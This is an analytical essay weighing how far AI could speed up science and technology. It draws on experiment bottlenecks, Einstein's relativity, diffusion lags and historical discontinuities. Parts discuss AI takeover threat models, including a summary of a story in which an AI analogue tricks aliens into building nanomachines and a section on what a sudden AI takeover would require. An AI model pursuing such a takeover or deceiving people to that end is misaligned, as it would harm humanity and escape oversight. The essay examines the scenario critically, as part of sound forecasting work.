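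Liang and Amodei also disagree about what limits progress. Amodei expects AI to speed up insight until experiments become the limit. Liang assumes that experiments speed up while insight stays slow, arguing that adding more agents does not shorten a chain of ideas. But Liang grants that an AI thinking 100 times faster than a person could get through a year of such a chain in a few days. If insight becomes 100 times faster and routine work ten times faster, overall progress is 11 times faster, and routine work takes up almost all the remaining time. Much of that routine work happens in the laboratory, and Liang's model leaves out physical delays.

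Shares like these are easy to misjudge even inside an AI company. Amodei told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in February 2026 that AI was already writing 90% of the lines of code at Anthropic, but he estimated the overall speedup from coding models at 15% to 20%. If a 20% speedup came from cutting the time for one part of the work to zero, that part had previously taken only a sixth of the total time. He said the speedup had been about 5% six months earlier and expected it to keep growing as the company removed other bottlenecks. He expects the future to be "extremely fast, but not instant".

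### Objections that the estimates are too low

In a LessWrong discussion of *Machines of Loving Grace*, several commenters found Amodei too cautious. One objected that he seems to imagine AI staying slightly above the best humans for five to ten years, without saying why it would stop there. The commenter thought that if AI beat top human experts in 2027 and humanity then went as fast as possible, energy production could grow more than ten-billion-fold by 2035. That would take at least 33 doublings in eight years, or about one every three months, and the commenter does not explain how anyone could build power stations that fast.

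Another commenter argued that human-like robots could run experiments at least ten times faster than people can, and that nanotechnology, if it is possible, could speed them up further. Robots would help most with steps limited by how fast people work, such as preparing samples, and least with steps that require waiting for cells to grow.

In a footnote to his essay, Amodei says he expects powerful AI to build still more powerful AI, but thinks this will matter less than people imagine because the other limits will hold it back. One commenter replied that AI could put many times more thought into each of those limits than civilisation has ever put into any subject, and saw no reason to be confident that it would find no way around them.

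## The case that a far greater intelligence needs few experiments

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares have tried to list the ways around. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) argues that an AI far smarter than people would probably wipe them out. A common objection is that such an AI would first have to wait for experiments, and they respond to it in an online supplement, *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*

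They concede that, by Amdahl's law, minds 1,000 times faster than human minds would not necessarily produce technology 1,000 times faster. But they think better reasoning can also reduce the number of experiments and the time each one takes.

### Faster thought and better thought

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom used the term "speed superintelligence" for a system that can do what a human mind does, only much faster. *On the potential of superfast minds* (Milan, 2024) quotes his example of a simulated brain running at 10,000 times human speed, which could write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon and would watch a dropped teacup sink towards the carpet for hours. *Superintelligence 5*, an online reading group's summary of the chapter, reports Bostrom's view that such a mind might cope with the slowness of the world partly by being very small or living in a virtual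 world, but neither would show it how a drug acts in a patient.

Bostrom also described a "quality superintelligence", which can do intellectual work that people cannot do in practice. The argument that few experiments are needed depends mostly on this kind, because a mind that learns more from each observation needs fewer of them.

Yudkowsky had made that argument in *That Alien Message*, a short story from May 2008. In a world where the average IQ is 140, stars begin to change brightness, one every second. The changes encode a picture of about four million bits. A second picture arrives ten years later, and then a third. By that time, physicists have largely worked out how objects move in the five-dimensional world the pictures show. The senders turn out to be slow and rather dim aliens who don't realize how much they have revealed. The story uses the humans to represent an AI and the aliens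 to represent us.

Yudkowsky concluded that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity, Albert Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame, though perhaps not as its leading hypothesis. In principle, a little data can rule out many theories. One bit can be expected to eliminate at most half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by their probability, so 20 well-chosen bits could pick out one theory from a million. Yudkowsky's ideal is Solomonoff induction, which considers every hypothesis a computer program can express and gives simpler ones higher starting odds, but carrying it out would take infinite computing power.

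The blogger and computational physicist titotal, in *could a superintelligence deduce*, objected that extra frames add almost nothing once an observer knows that the apple accelerates steadily. The video also can't show that objects attract each other. Two 100-gram apples half a metre apart do so with a force of about three trillionths of a newton, and a gentle breeze pushes on them billions of times harder. To measure this kind of attraction in the 18th century, Henry Cavendish needed very heavy balls, a delicate balance and an enclosure to keep out draughts. The apple's fall doesn't establish gravity either, because a camera on an accelerating spaceship would record the same motion without it.

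This refutes a stronger claim than Yudkowsky made, since he said only that the theory would be under consideration. He also wrote that a bit provides no information about a quantity uncorrelated with it. But an engineer needs to know which hypothesis is true, and millions of bits about the colour of an apple do not help with that.

### What Mercury's orbit already showed

Yudkowsky and Soares's main historical example is general relativity. Einstein completed the theory in November 1915. On 29 May 1919, two British expeditions photographed stars near the Sun during a total eclipse to measure how far the Sun's gravity bent their light. Yudkowsky and Soares write that it took eight years to test the theory on new data, but by the dates in Lemos (2019), *Shadow of the Moon and general relativity*, it took three and a half. (Eight years is the time since Einstein's first published estimate of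 the bending, in 1911, which was half the correct value.) They argue that the wait held nothing up, because older data had already shown that the theory was right.

Those data came from Mercury. The point where the planet passes closest to the Sun shifts slightly each century. The pull of the other planets explained about 530 arcseconds of the shift (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree) but left another 45, give or take 5, unexplained. Janssen and Renn (2021), in *Einstein and the Perihelion Motion of Mercury*, recount that on 18 November 1915 Einstein showed that his theory predicted an additional shift of 43 arcseconds.

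*The Epistemic Value of Novel Predictive Success in Scientific and Criminal Investigations* (2025) argues that how strongly evidence supports a theory depends on how probable the evidence is under each competing theory, though some philosophers have doubted that evidence people knew of beforehand can support a theory. By this standard, a theory gains most when it makes a sharp prediction that comes true. Jefferys and Berger (1992), in *Ockham's Razor and Bayesian Analysis*, use the example of a coin that may have two heads. Ten heads in a row are certain if the coin has two heads but have only one chance in 1,024 if it is fair, so seeing them multiplies the odds that it has two heads by 1,024.

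The same calculation works for Mercury. Suppose a rival theory has an adjustable constant that could produce any extra shift from −100 to +100 arcseconds, all equally likely. The chance of measuring a value between 40 and 50 is 5% under that theory and about 64% under general relativity, if the 5-arcsecond uncertainty is a standard error. The measurement therefore multiplies the odds on Einstein's theory by about 13. Someone who had thought the adjustable theory 100 times more likely would still have thought it nearly eight times more likely afterward.

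Anyone who was almost certain before 1919 therefore needed other reasons, and there were some. Yudkowsky argued in *Einstein's Speed* (2008) that Einstein had learned from the known laws of physics what a new one should look like. Einstein's theory also explained why heavy and light objects fall at the same rate. And the obvious way to rescue Newton's theory had failed. When Uranus strayed from its predicted path, astronomers had proposed an unseen planet and found Neptune. They proposed another to explain Mercury's orbit, but observations left almost no room for a planet there, as Costa explains in *Evidence and Elimination* (2025).

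### Theories that lost

Yudkowsky wrote that Einstein had reasoned for years without making a mistake that he needed further evidence to correct. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson commented that Einstein had pursued a wrong approach from 1913 to 1915, and abandoned it partly because it predicted too small a shift in Mercury's orbit. Yudkowsky accepted the correction. As Janssen and Renn describe, Einstein and his friend Michele Besso had calculated in 1913 that a draft of general relativity explained only 18 arcseconds of the shift. Einstein kept quiet about the result and continued working on the draft.

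He also had competitors, including the Finnish physicist Gunnar Nordström. *General Relativity Revisited* (2016) quotes the physicist Abraham Pais calling Nordström's theory the first logically consistent relativistic field theory of gravitation. According to *On the emergence of Lorentzian signature and scalar gravity* (2008), the theory gets both the size and direction of Mercury's extra shift wrong.

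This history partly supports Yudkowsky and Soares. Old data counted against both Nordström's theory and Einstein's draft, and Einstein found the right equations by thinking for two more years, with no new experiment. But in 1913, even a perfect calculation of the odds between the two theories would have picked a wrong one, because nobody had yet proposed the correct theory.

From 1918, Hermann Weyl, Arthur Eddington and Einstein himself relied on elegance as they tried to unite gravity and electromagnetism in a single theory, and none of them succeeded. These failures are less well known than Einstein's earlier success, so a survey of famous physicists makes armchair reasoning look more reliable than it is. Yudkowsky warned of this bias, though he thought Einstein had succeeded too often for luck to explain it.

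He would reply to the failures that a better reasoner assigns the odds correctly. It would not become overconfident in a theory because the theory was beautiful, and nine in ten of the claims it considered 90% likely would be true. An AI like this would seldom be badly misled. But the correct odds can be close to even, and then the AI still needs an experiment. It also needs initial assumptions about which theories are more likely, such as a preference for simple ones. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) points out that an equation can be simple in one coordinate system and complicated in another, so this preference depends on the language in which the theories are written. The choice of language matters little when there is plenty of data, but the argument is that the AI could manage with less.

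### Six ways to shorten the wait

Yudkowsky and Soares list six ways thought can save time on experiments. The most powerful is using existing data, because it takes no laboratory time. The data on Mercury are one example. Another is Goodenough's paper, which already described the electrode Yoshino needed.

If existing data don't answer a question, there may be a quicker test. Astronomers in 1919 needed an eclipse to test relativity's prediction that the Sun bends starlight. Relativity also predicts that a clock on a GPS satellite gains about 38 millionths of a second a day on a clock on the ground, so a civilisation that already had satellites and atomic clocks could check the theory within a day.

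Many rough tests run at once can replace one slow, precise test. If 100 measurements are each off by about 10% at random, their average is off by about 1%, and making them all at once takes no longer than making one. This works only if the errors are independent. The 1919 eclipse expeditions used three instruments to test general relativity, which predicted a deflection of 1.75 arcseconds. According to *A Century of Light-Bending Measurements* (2020), two instruments gave 1.61 and 1.98, while the third was out of focus and gave 0.93. A thousand more photographs through that telescope would have shared the same error, so averaging them would not have brought the result closer to the true value. The astronomers discarded that instrument's result, and philosophers later accused them of bias. *The 1919 Eclipse Results that Verified General Relativity and Their Later Detractors* (Gilmore and Tausch-Pebody,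 2020) reanalysed the data and defended the decision.

Researchers can also test candidates in mixtures and work out from the combined results which one is effective. Suppose exactly one of 1,000 compounds kills a certain bacterium. A chemist numbers them in binary, which takes ten digits, and prepares ten mixtures. The first contains every compound whose first digit is 1, the second every compound whose second digit is 1, and so on. The mixtures that kill the bacterium show which digits of the effective compound's number are 1, so ten simultaneous tests can replace 1,000 separate ones. If two compounds work, or one blocks another, the results can point to the wrong compound, and the chemist has to work out what happened or test again.

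Better apparatus can speed up every later experiment. Yudkowsky and Soares mention the Human Genome Project, which finished early partly because equipment improved, and imagine a bacterium that takes instructions by radio and makes any drug an AI selects for testing. Nobody has built one, and developing it would require many experiments on ordinary, slow cells.

Finally, a designer can sometimes skip the test by building something that works whichever hypothesis is true. Yudkowsky and Soares write that GPS satellites carried two clocks, one that used Einstein's theory and one that did not. On the first test satellite with a caesium clock, launched in 1977, this was actually one clock with a relativistic correction that engineers could switch on from the ground. The precaution was easy because they had only two possibilities to prepare for.

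### What a sudden takeover would require

Each of these methods saves some time in some cases. An AI could leap ahead of everyone else in physical technology within days or weeks only if the methods worked together at nearly every step.

Suppose a project has a serial depth of 20 and each experiment takes a week. Existing data make ten of the experiments unnecessary, mixed tests reduce the other ten rounds to five, and a faster method cuts each round from a week to a day. The project shrinks from 20 weeks to five days. If it also needs a final six-month test that nobody can shorten, such as one for whether a material decays, the total falls only from 46 weeks to 27, which makes the project 1.7 times as fast.

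An AI that skips the tests and relies on its predictions can fail even if each prediction is probably right. If a design depends on 20 independent predictions, each with a 95% chance of being right, the chance that all are right is only 36%. At 99% each, it is 82%. Designing for both possibilities helps when only a few predictions are in doubt, but 20 uncertain predictions with two possible outcomes each produce about a million combinations. A failed first attempt matters little if the AI can try again the next day unnoticed, but if each attempt takes months, rivals have time to catch up or intervene.

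Gravity is also an unusually favourable case, because few things affect a planet's motion and astronomers had recorded planetary positions for centuries. Yoshino had no such records showing which carbon would work in his battery. Most of medicine and materials science is closer to Yoshino's problem than to explaining Mercury's orbit.

*That Alien Message* ends with a takeover. The humans get onto the aliens' internet, work out alien biology, and trick an alien into mixing chemicals that assemble themselves into tiny machines. This takes three alien days, which give the humans half a billion years to think. The humans also read the aliens' physics papers, so their success depends on experiments the aliens have already done.

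Yudkowsky and Soares offer space probes as evidence that people can manage with few trials when each one is expensive. Engineers do get many probes right on the first launch, but they also spend years shaking, heating and freezing the parts on the ground, and most of the parts are types that have flown before.

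## What history shows about how long technologies take to spread

Even a design that works on the first attempt changes little until people build it, buy it and learn to use it. For most technologies on record, this took decades. People who expect AI to change the world slowly treat these delays as evidence about the future, while those who expect faster change think the delays came largely from a shortage of money, urgency or skilled people, which AI could relieve. History offers a partial test of these views because it shows which technologies spread faster and, in a few cases, why.

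### The S-shaped curve

Adoption usually starts slowly, speeds up, and slows again when few potential users remain. In 1957 the economist Zvi Griliches traced this S-shape in the share of American corn land that farmers planted with hybrid seed. Fink, Menéndez and Raffo (2026), in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, a working paper from the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), describe it with the logistic curve, which can be written as

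Y = M / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀)))

Here Y is the share of potential users who have adopted the technology by year t, M is the share who eventually will, r is the growth rate, and t₀ is the year when adoption reaches half of M. Each year, the ratio of people who have adopted to people who still will grows by a factor of e^r. This ratio is 1 to 9 at 10% of final adoption and 9 to 1 at 90%, so it has to grow 81-fold, which takes ln(81)/r years. If r is 0.2, that is about 22 years. The earlier rise from 1% to 10% takes 12 years, so a technology can still be on course even if few people have adopted it after a decade.

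Economists explain the S-shape in several ways, and how much AI could change depends on which explanation is right. If people adopt a technology after hearing about it from earlier users, AI advisers could speed adoption by telling everyone at once. If buyers instead differ in how much they would gain, and each waits until the price is low enough, better information does little for someone who cannot yet afford, for example, a car.

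### First arrival and intensity of use

A country may get its first telephones decades before most homes have one. Economists therefore distinguish between the adoption lag and the intensity of use. The adoption lag is the number of years between a technology's invention and its first use in a country, and the intensity of use is how much people there use it after that.

Comin and Hobijn (2010), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, estimated adoption lags for 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries and found an average of 45 years. Statistics often begin only after a technology has arrived, so this line of research infers the arrival date from the shape of later growth. In simplified form, the equation is

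ln(use) = a + b × t + c × ln(t − τ − D)

where τ is the year of invention, D is the adoption lag, and a, b and c are constants that the researchers fit to the data. The last term adds growth of c divided by the number of years since arrival. If c is 1, that is about 20% a year five years after arrival, but only 2% after fifty. Fast growth that is tailing off therefore points to a recent arrival, and steady growth to an old one. A low value of a means that people use the technology little, however early it came.

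Fink and colleagues applied this approach to 31 technologies in 139 countries and found an average lag of 41 years. The method is rough and sometimes dates a technology's arrival before its invention. They kept only the 57% of estimates that were statistically precise and placed arrival no more than ten years before invention.

These averages also mix rich and poor countries. For a technology invented in 1900, the trend lines that Fink and colleagues fitted imply a lag of about 23 years in advanced economies and 35 years in developing ones. The lower figure is the better starting point for estimating how soon a leading country could use an invention.

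On average, developing economies use a technology about 53% as intensively as advanced economies do. Among technologies invented before 1990, the newer ones arrived sooner, but this gap was wider for them.

### Are the lags getting shorter?

Fink and colleagues report that the average lag fell from 50 years for technologies invented before 1950 to 15 years for those invented after 2000. The 15-year figure does not match their results for individual technologies. The only two in the sample from after 2000 are 3G and 4G mobile networks, which have average lags of seven and two years. The average for all technologies in the sample invented since 1950 is about 17 years, which is closer to 15.

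| Technology | Start of the count | Average lag |
|---|---|---|
| Telephone | 1876 | 51 years |
| Electricity | 1882 | 49 years |
| Cars | 1885 | 39 years |
| Solar power | 1954, first silicon cell | 56 years |
| Electric cars | 1973, a General Motors prototype | 37 years |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 years |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 years |
| 4G | 2009, commercial launch in Norway | 2 years |

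Part of the contrast arises because the count for solar power starts with a laboratory cell, while the count for 4G starts with a network already on sale. The 4G count therefore leaves out the years engineers spent developing the network. The 4G data also record how many people live within reach of a network, rather than how many use one.

The fall is probably also overstated because slow recent technologies are missing. Fink and colleagues chose technologies that had already spread widely, so an invention from 2009 that will take 40 years to spread cannot be among them. Slow countries are missing too. The 4G data end in 2023, so no country can show a lag of more than 14 years, while the longest lags for steam and motor ships are about 180 years. If a technology reaches half of all countries after four years and the other half after 40, the true average lag is 22 years, but a researcher who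 looks after 14 years will find an average of four.

The speed of the decline depends heavily on these recent cases. Among technologies invented before 1990, the lag shrank by about 0.9% with each later year of invention, a rate that halves it in 75 years. Among those invented after 1990, it shrank by 5.7%, which halves it in 12 years. But the later group consists only of 2G, 3G and 4G, and each new generation could use the previous one's masts, companies and customers. If the older trend continued, a technology invented in 2026 would have a lag of about ten years, which is still much shorter than the historical average.

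### Power stations, cars and steam engines

Heavy equipment has usually taken longer. In *How long does innovation and commercialisation in the energy sectors take?*, Gross, Hanna and colleagues (2018) followed 13 successful innovations from the first laboratory test or prototype until the number in use reached 20% of its peak. This took between 20 years (the LCD television) and 69 years (the car), with a median of 32. Technologies for generating electricity took a median of 43 years, compared with 27 for consumer products and other equipment that uses energy. One likely reason is that power stations last for decades, so their owners seldom need new ones.

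The figure for the car partly reflects the definition of widespread use as 20% of the peak number. Americans had 258 million household vehicles in 2014, so by this measure the car became widespread only in 1954, when they had 53 million. Growth in population and income kept raising the peak, and so raised the 20% threshold. For newer products that are still spreading, the measure understates the time they take, because Gross and colleagues use the current number as the peak. The sample also leaves out technologies that failed.

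The median innovation took 18 years to reach the market, and the median time from there to widespread use was also 18 years. Better thinking could probably shorten the first period more than the second. But even if AI eliminated development time, a typical innovation in this group would still take about 18 years to spread, unless the way people bought and installed it also changed.

Bento and Wilson (2016), in *Measuring the duration of formative phases for energy technologies*, studied an earlier stage, the formative phase, which is the period of trial and small-scale use before a technology is scaled up. They measured it from the first repeated commercial production until 2.5% of potential users had adopted the technology. For 16 energy technologies, it lasted 22 years on average, ranging from four years for a method of refining oil to 85 for the stationary steam engine. Without the steam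 engine, the average falls to 18.

Bento and Wilson found no clear sign that newer technologies get through the formative phase faster, which is another reason to doubt the steepest version of the WIPO trend. Technologies that could directly replace an existing one took 17 years on average, and those that needed new infrastructure or habits took 31, but the sample is so small that the difference could be due to chance. Three of the four technologies with the shortest formative phases were the refining method, jet aircraft and nuclear power, which all benefited from military demand around the Second World War.

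### Transitions that took only a few years

Some energy transitions have gone much faster. *The history and politics of energy transitions* (Sovacool, 2016) lists ten that took between one and 16 years to go from 1% to 25% of their market and together affected almost a billion people. One of the ten, Ontario's exit from coal, was a fall in market share rather than a rise. In Indonesia, the government gave households a free gas stove and a first cylinder of gas, cut subsidies for kerosene, and built terminals to distribute the gas. The number of gas stoves rose from 3 million to 43 million between 2007 and 2009. Chinese programmes put improved stoves into 185 million homes between 1983 and 1998. In France, nuclear power took 11 years to grow from 1% to 25%.

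Sovacool thinks the slow and fast views are both partly right, because the measured time depends largely on what one counts. Gross and colleagues count 39 years for French nuclear power instead of 11, because they start with the invention, in 1941. Most of the extra years were spent developing reactors and running the first few. A country can move quickly if it waits for others to do this work, but someone still has to do it first.

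Grubler, Wilson and Nemet (2016) objected in *Apples, oranges, and consistent comparisons of the temporal dynamics of energy transitions* that several of the fast cases are not comparable with the slow ones. Brazil's flex-fuel cars, which can run on petrol or ethanol, made up about 90% of new cars sold in 2009 but only 40% of registered cars in 2010. As with electric cars, the mix of cars on the road changed much more slowly than the mix of new cars sold.

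Sovacool also stopped measuring at 25% of the market instead of 50%, but this shortened his transition times by less than the half that Grubler and colleagues claim. On the logistic curve, which they use themselves, going from 1% to 50% takes 1.3 times as long as going from 1% to 25%, because ln(99)/ln(33) is 1.31. The 11 years for French nuclear power would become about 14, rather than 22.

Their stronger objection is that the fast transitions mostly put a proven technology into existing systems. They support this by comparing transport in the United States and the Soviet Union. Replacing steam locomotives, measured from 10% to 90% of the change, took 12 years in the United States and 13 in the Soviet Union. Upgrading the tracks took 26 and 27 years, although the two countries made different improvements. Growth of the whole transport network, including roads, railways, waterways and airways,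 took about 80 years in both.

The two countries had such different economies that market institutions alone probably do not explain these times. But neither country had abundant engineers or robots, so the match does not prove that the times were close to a physical minimum. Sovacool and Geels replied to the critics that different parts of an energy system change at different speeds, and called for more attention to what accelerates adoption, such as rapid falls in cost.

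### Why electricity took decades to change the factory

The economist Paul David used the history of electricity to explain why computers had so far done little for productivity. David (1990) pointed out that in 1900, about two decades after Thomas Edison's first generating stations, factories still got only around 5% of their mechanical drive from electric motors. That share took roughly another two decades to reach half. *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*, an essay on David's work, notes that only 3% of homes had electric lighting at the turn of the century.

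David and Wright (1999) report in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* that electricity's share of factory power then rose from just over 50% in 1919 to nearly 80% in 1929. This increase and the earlier rise from 5% to 50% fit a single logistic curve well. The earlier rise took 20 years, which implies a logistic growth rate of about 0.15 a year, and the later one took ten years, which implies about 0.14. At those rates, the move from 10% to 90% takes about 30 years.

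In a steam-powered factory, an engine turned long shafts, and belts carried the motion to the machines. At first, many owners used electric motors only to turn sections of the old shafts. Devine (1983) recounts in *From Shafts to Wires* that by 1930 manufacturers had moved towards giving each machine its own motor. Without heavy shafts overhead, a factory could be a light, single-storey building with its machines arranged in the order of the work. Workers could also alter one department without shutting down the whole plant.

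The gains came late. Output per unit of labour and capital in American manufacturing grew by less than 1% a year for about three decades, then by more than 5% a year between 1919 and 1929. The improvement reached almost every industry.

Owners needed time to work out the new layout, but David and Wright attribute most of the slow start to old plants that still worked and were unprofitable to replace. If factories last 40 years and owners replace them only when they wear out, 2.5% change each year, and half have changed after 20 years. Conditions that a better factory plan would not have changed also improved later. Electricity from regional power companies became much cheaper after 1914–17, and investment in new plants was high in the 1920s. The end of mass immigration from Europe helped raise real industrial wages by 50% to 70%, which David and Wright think led employers to reorganise work.

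### Software on devices people already own

A chatbot needs no new building and usually no new device. Fink and colleagues report that ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in late 2022, was attracting about 500 million users a month by the middle of 2023. When generative AI tools first appeared, more than 70% of their traffic came from the United States, but a month later only about 25% did, because people in other countries had taken them up so quickly. AI has largely escaped the historical pattern of slow first arrival because computers, phones and the internet had already spread over several decades.

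Intensity of use has grown more slowly, though faster than most forecasters predicted. In October 2026, the writer Benjamin Todd reviewed 18 months of forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). He reports that AI assisted 5.7% of work tasks at the end of 2025, when most forecasters had expected 4%. The combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic reached a rate of $100 billion a year by July 2026. Superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting geopolitical events, had expected $90 billion by the end of the year. The two companies have grown extraordinarily fast, but $100 billion is still less than a thousandth of world output.

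It is hard to tell from the early part of an S-curve where it will level off. The curve up to 5.7% looks almost the same whether AI ends up assisting 40% of work tasks or 90%.

Todd found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI's progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, while the heads of AI companies slightly overestimated it. Todd had predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. It scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher expected AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026.

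Some forecasters did better over a shorter period. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* covers a survey whose median forecast of 40% for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was almost exactly right. The same group predicted 62% on a cybersecurity test, far below the actual result of 82%.

These errors mostly concerned AI's abilities and sales. Todd judges that most forecasters were right to predict that AI would not yet have a large effect on GDP or employment. Hanania, in *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, is puzzled by the lack of disruption because AI has improved as fast as its builders said it would. The history of electricity makes this less puzzling, since factories had electric motors for decades before productivity surged. But AI may not take as long, because a firm can rearrange office work without waiting for its building to wear out,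 and AI, unlike an electric motor, can help plan the change.

The speed at which chatbots spread is poor evidence of how fast physical products that AI might design would spread. A new kind of reactor would still have to go through something like the formative phase that Bento and Wilson measured, and a new drug would first need clinical trials.

### What an average lag can show

An average lag combines years spent on development, waiting for prices to fall or incomes to rise, and using up old equipment. None of these studies measured how much of that time extra thinking would have saved. They also cover only periods when skilled work was scarce, so they include no case like those Amodei or MacAskill and Moorhouse describe.

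Even the length of time that owners keep old equipment is not fixed. They have reason to scrap a working machine when buying and running a new one would cost less than running the old one. Suppose an old machine costs $100 a year to run, and a new one costs $50 a year to finance and $60 to run. The owner keeps the old one because the new one would cost $110 a year. If a better design cuts the new machine's running cost to $30, its total cost falls to $80, and replacing the old machine immediately saves $20 a year. A large enough improvement could therefore make owners replace equipment long before it wears out. The limits would then be how fast manufacturers could produce the new machines and how easily owners could borrow the money to buy them.

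The fastest cases are a better guide to what is possible than the average. Indonesia's stoves show that tens of millions of homes can switch within about three years when the product already exists, fits into an ordinary kitchen and costs the household almost nothing. AI could help more products meet the first two conditions by designing them quickly and to suit existing equipment. A technology that needs its own infrastructure is harder to speed up. Grubler and colleagues compared two national railway networks, and the faster one took 37 years to grow from 10% to 90% of its full length. To do much better, a country would need far more construction capacity as well as better plans.

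## Discoveries and crash programmes that moved unusually fast

Railways and power stations spread slowly, but a few technologies have improved more in one step than in the century before it. AI that supplied more good ideas could produce more of these jumps if good ideas were their main cause, but it would help less if they needed a war, a pandemic or decades of earlier research.

### Ten jumps of more than a century

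The research group AI Impacts spent several years looking for discontinuities in the history of technology. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, reports results for 37 trends, or 38 by the count in her summary. Ten events clearly brought more than a century of progress at once on at least one measure, and five others clearly brought between ten and 100 years. Another 48 beat the expected trend by at least ten years, but the earlier data were too noisy or sparse to show whether this was remarkable.

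The table lists the ten largest clear cases, with sizes from AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the group last updated in 2020.

| Event | Year | What jumped | Years of earlier progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser | about 2650 BC | Height of structures | more than 1,000 |
| The steamship *Great Eastern* | 1858 | Size of ships | about 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph | 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
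| Second transatlantic telegraph | 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun | 1918 | Altitude reached | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight | 1919 | Speed of crossing | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge | 1931 | Length of span | more than 100 |
| Nuclear weapons | 1945 | Explosive energy per kilogram | about 7,000 |
| Intercontinental missile | 1957 | Speed of crossing with a weapon | about 500 |
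| The superconductor YBCO | 1987 | Highest working temperature | 140 |

AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* measures a jump by how long the old trend would have taken to get as far. In its example, a record stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year, and now a new machine reaches 800. The extra 200 units would have taken 100 years at that rate, and five have passed, so the machine is 95 years early. If the record had been rising by 20 units a year, the same machine would be only five years early. A jump of many years can therefore reflect slow earlier progress as much as a great invention.

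The result also depends on which curve the researchers fit to past data. The *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship size. But British warships had been growing faster than exponentially, and the ship was only 11 to 13 years ahead of a curve that fits them better.

### Thresholds that turn steady progress into a jump

Four of the ten jumps involved crossing the Atlantic, and a machine can't set a transatlantic record until it has the range to cross. The Wright brothers' 1903 aircraft flew at about 30 miles per hour, roughly the average speed of the fastest ocean liner in 1909. With enough range, it would have been only about six years ahead of ships, but it could fly only a few hundred feet. Aircraft kept getting faster without affecting the record until 1919, when 16 years of improvement showed up in a single jump as John Alcock and Arthur Brown flew across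 about four times as fast as the best liner.

Ballistic missiles were bound to cause a jump in the transatlantic speed record. A ballistic missile coasts for most of its flight, like a thrown stone, so its range depends on its speed. Grace estimates that one with just enough range to cross the Atlantic would travel at about 7,000 knots, while the fastest aircraft in the group's list of transatlantic records flew at 288. People could have predicted the jump from the steady improvement of rockets, but not from the transatlantic record alone.

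### How common jumps are

Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32%, contained at least one clear jump of more than a century's progress. AI Impacts treats this as a loose upper limit for similar technologies, because its researchers deliberately picked trends that looked likely to contain jumps. They also judged for themselves which jumps were clear. Grace expects that many small errors remain, but would be surprised if the list of ten gained or lost more than three entries.

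*A prior for technological discontinuities* (Sempere, 2020) uses a less selective sample of 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list. Sempere judged, mostly from their Wikipedia articles, that 12 had gone through a big discontinuity. He guessed that a third of these would survive a stricter check, which would leave four in 50, or 8%. AI Impacts had already studied eight of the 50 technologies and found discontinuities in three. These rough numbers suggest that discontinuities are uncommon but not extremely rare.

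Most of the discontinuities in the AI Impacts data were in features that were not the main purpose of the work, such as the size of a ship. Measures of these features had 4.6 discontinuities each on average, including the unclear ones, compared with 0.7 for all other measures. The *Great Eastern* lost money for years and never filled its holds. The first transatlantic telegraph took 16 hours to send 98 words and failed after about a month. Even the atomic bomb was not clearly cheaper than TNT. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* puts the cost of an additional early bomb at $16,800 per ton of TNT it could replace, in 2014 dollars, compared with about $10,500 for the TNT.

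One possible reason, raised in AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?*, is that people work hard to improve what they care about most, and so find the many small gains available. Penicillin fits this pattern. It made syphilis treatment much less unpleasant, but AI Impacts found no discontinuity in American deaths from the disease, because an earlier drug was already reducing them.

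### The atomic bomb

In December 1938 the German chemist Otto Hahn discovered fission, the splitting of uranium atoms by neutrons. On 16 July 1945 American scientists tested an atomic bomb in the New Mexico desert. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, divides the six and a half years between the discovery and a usable weapon into half a year without serious government involvement, three years of minor commitment and three years of all-out effort. The last three years, usually called the Manhattan Project, cost more than 100 times as much as the previous three. At its peak the project used 0.4% of American economic output and employed about 125,000 people.

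Much of the early delay came from administration rather than physics. British scientists worked out much of the theory and sent a report to the United States, where the head of the American programme filed it away without showing it to his scientists. Mark Oliphant, an Australian physicist in the British programme, flew over to find out why nobody had replied.

General Leslie Groves took charge of the Manhattan Project in September 1942. When he asked how much nuclear material a bomb would need, scientists told him their estimate could be wrong by a factor of ten either way. Lenfle (2011), in *The strategy of parallel approaches in projects with unforeseeable uncertainty*, describes how the project dealt with such uncertainty by pursuing two nuclear materials, several ways of producing them and more than one bomb design at once. To save time, its leaders also decided to skip the pilot phase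 and go directly from research to full-scale production.

The parallel routes proved necessary. In April 1944 the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos received its first plutonium from a reactor. Atoms in this plutonium split spontaneously five times as often as those in earlier samples, which scientists had made in a particle accelerator. By July the laboratory's leaders knew that their main design would not work with plutonium, because the material would react too early and make the bomb fizzle. But a small group had been studying another design as a backup. Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, reorganised the staff around that design within two weeks, and the design worked a year later.

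Better thinking could have sped up work on the atomic bomb at several points. Physicists had been splitting uranium since 1934 without realising it. The British and Germans both measured graphite incorrectly and rejected it as a reactor material, and the Germans never found the mistake. American engineers gave up on separating uranium with centrifuges, but after the war small teams made centrifuges work with fairly minor changes. These centrifuges were about 50 times as efficient as the methods the Manhattan Project had used.

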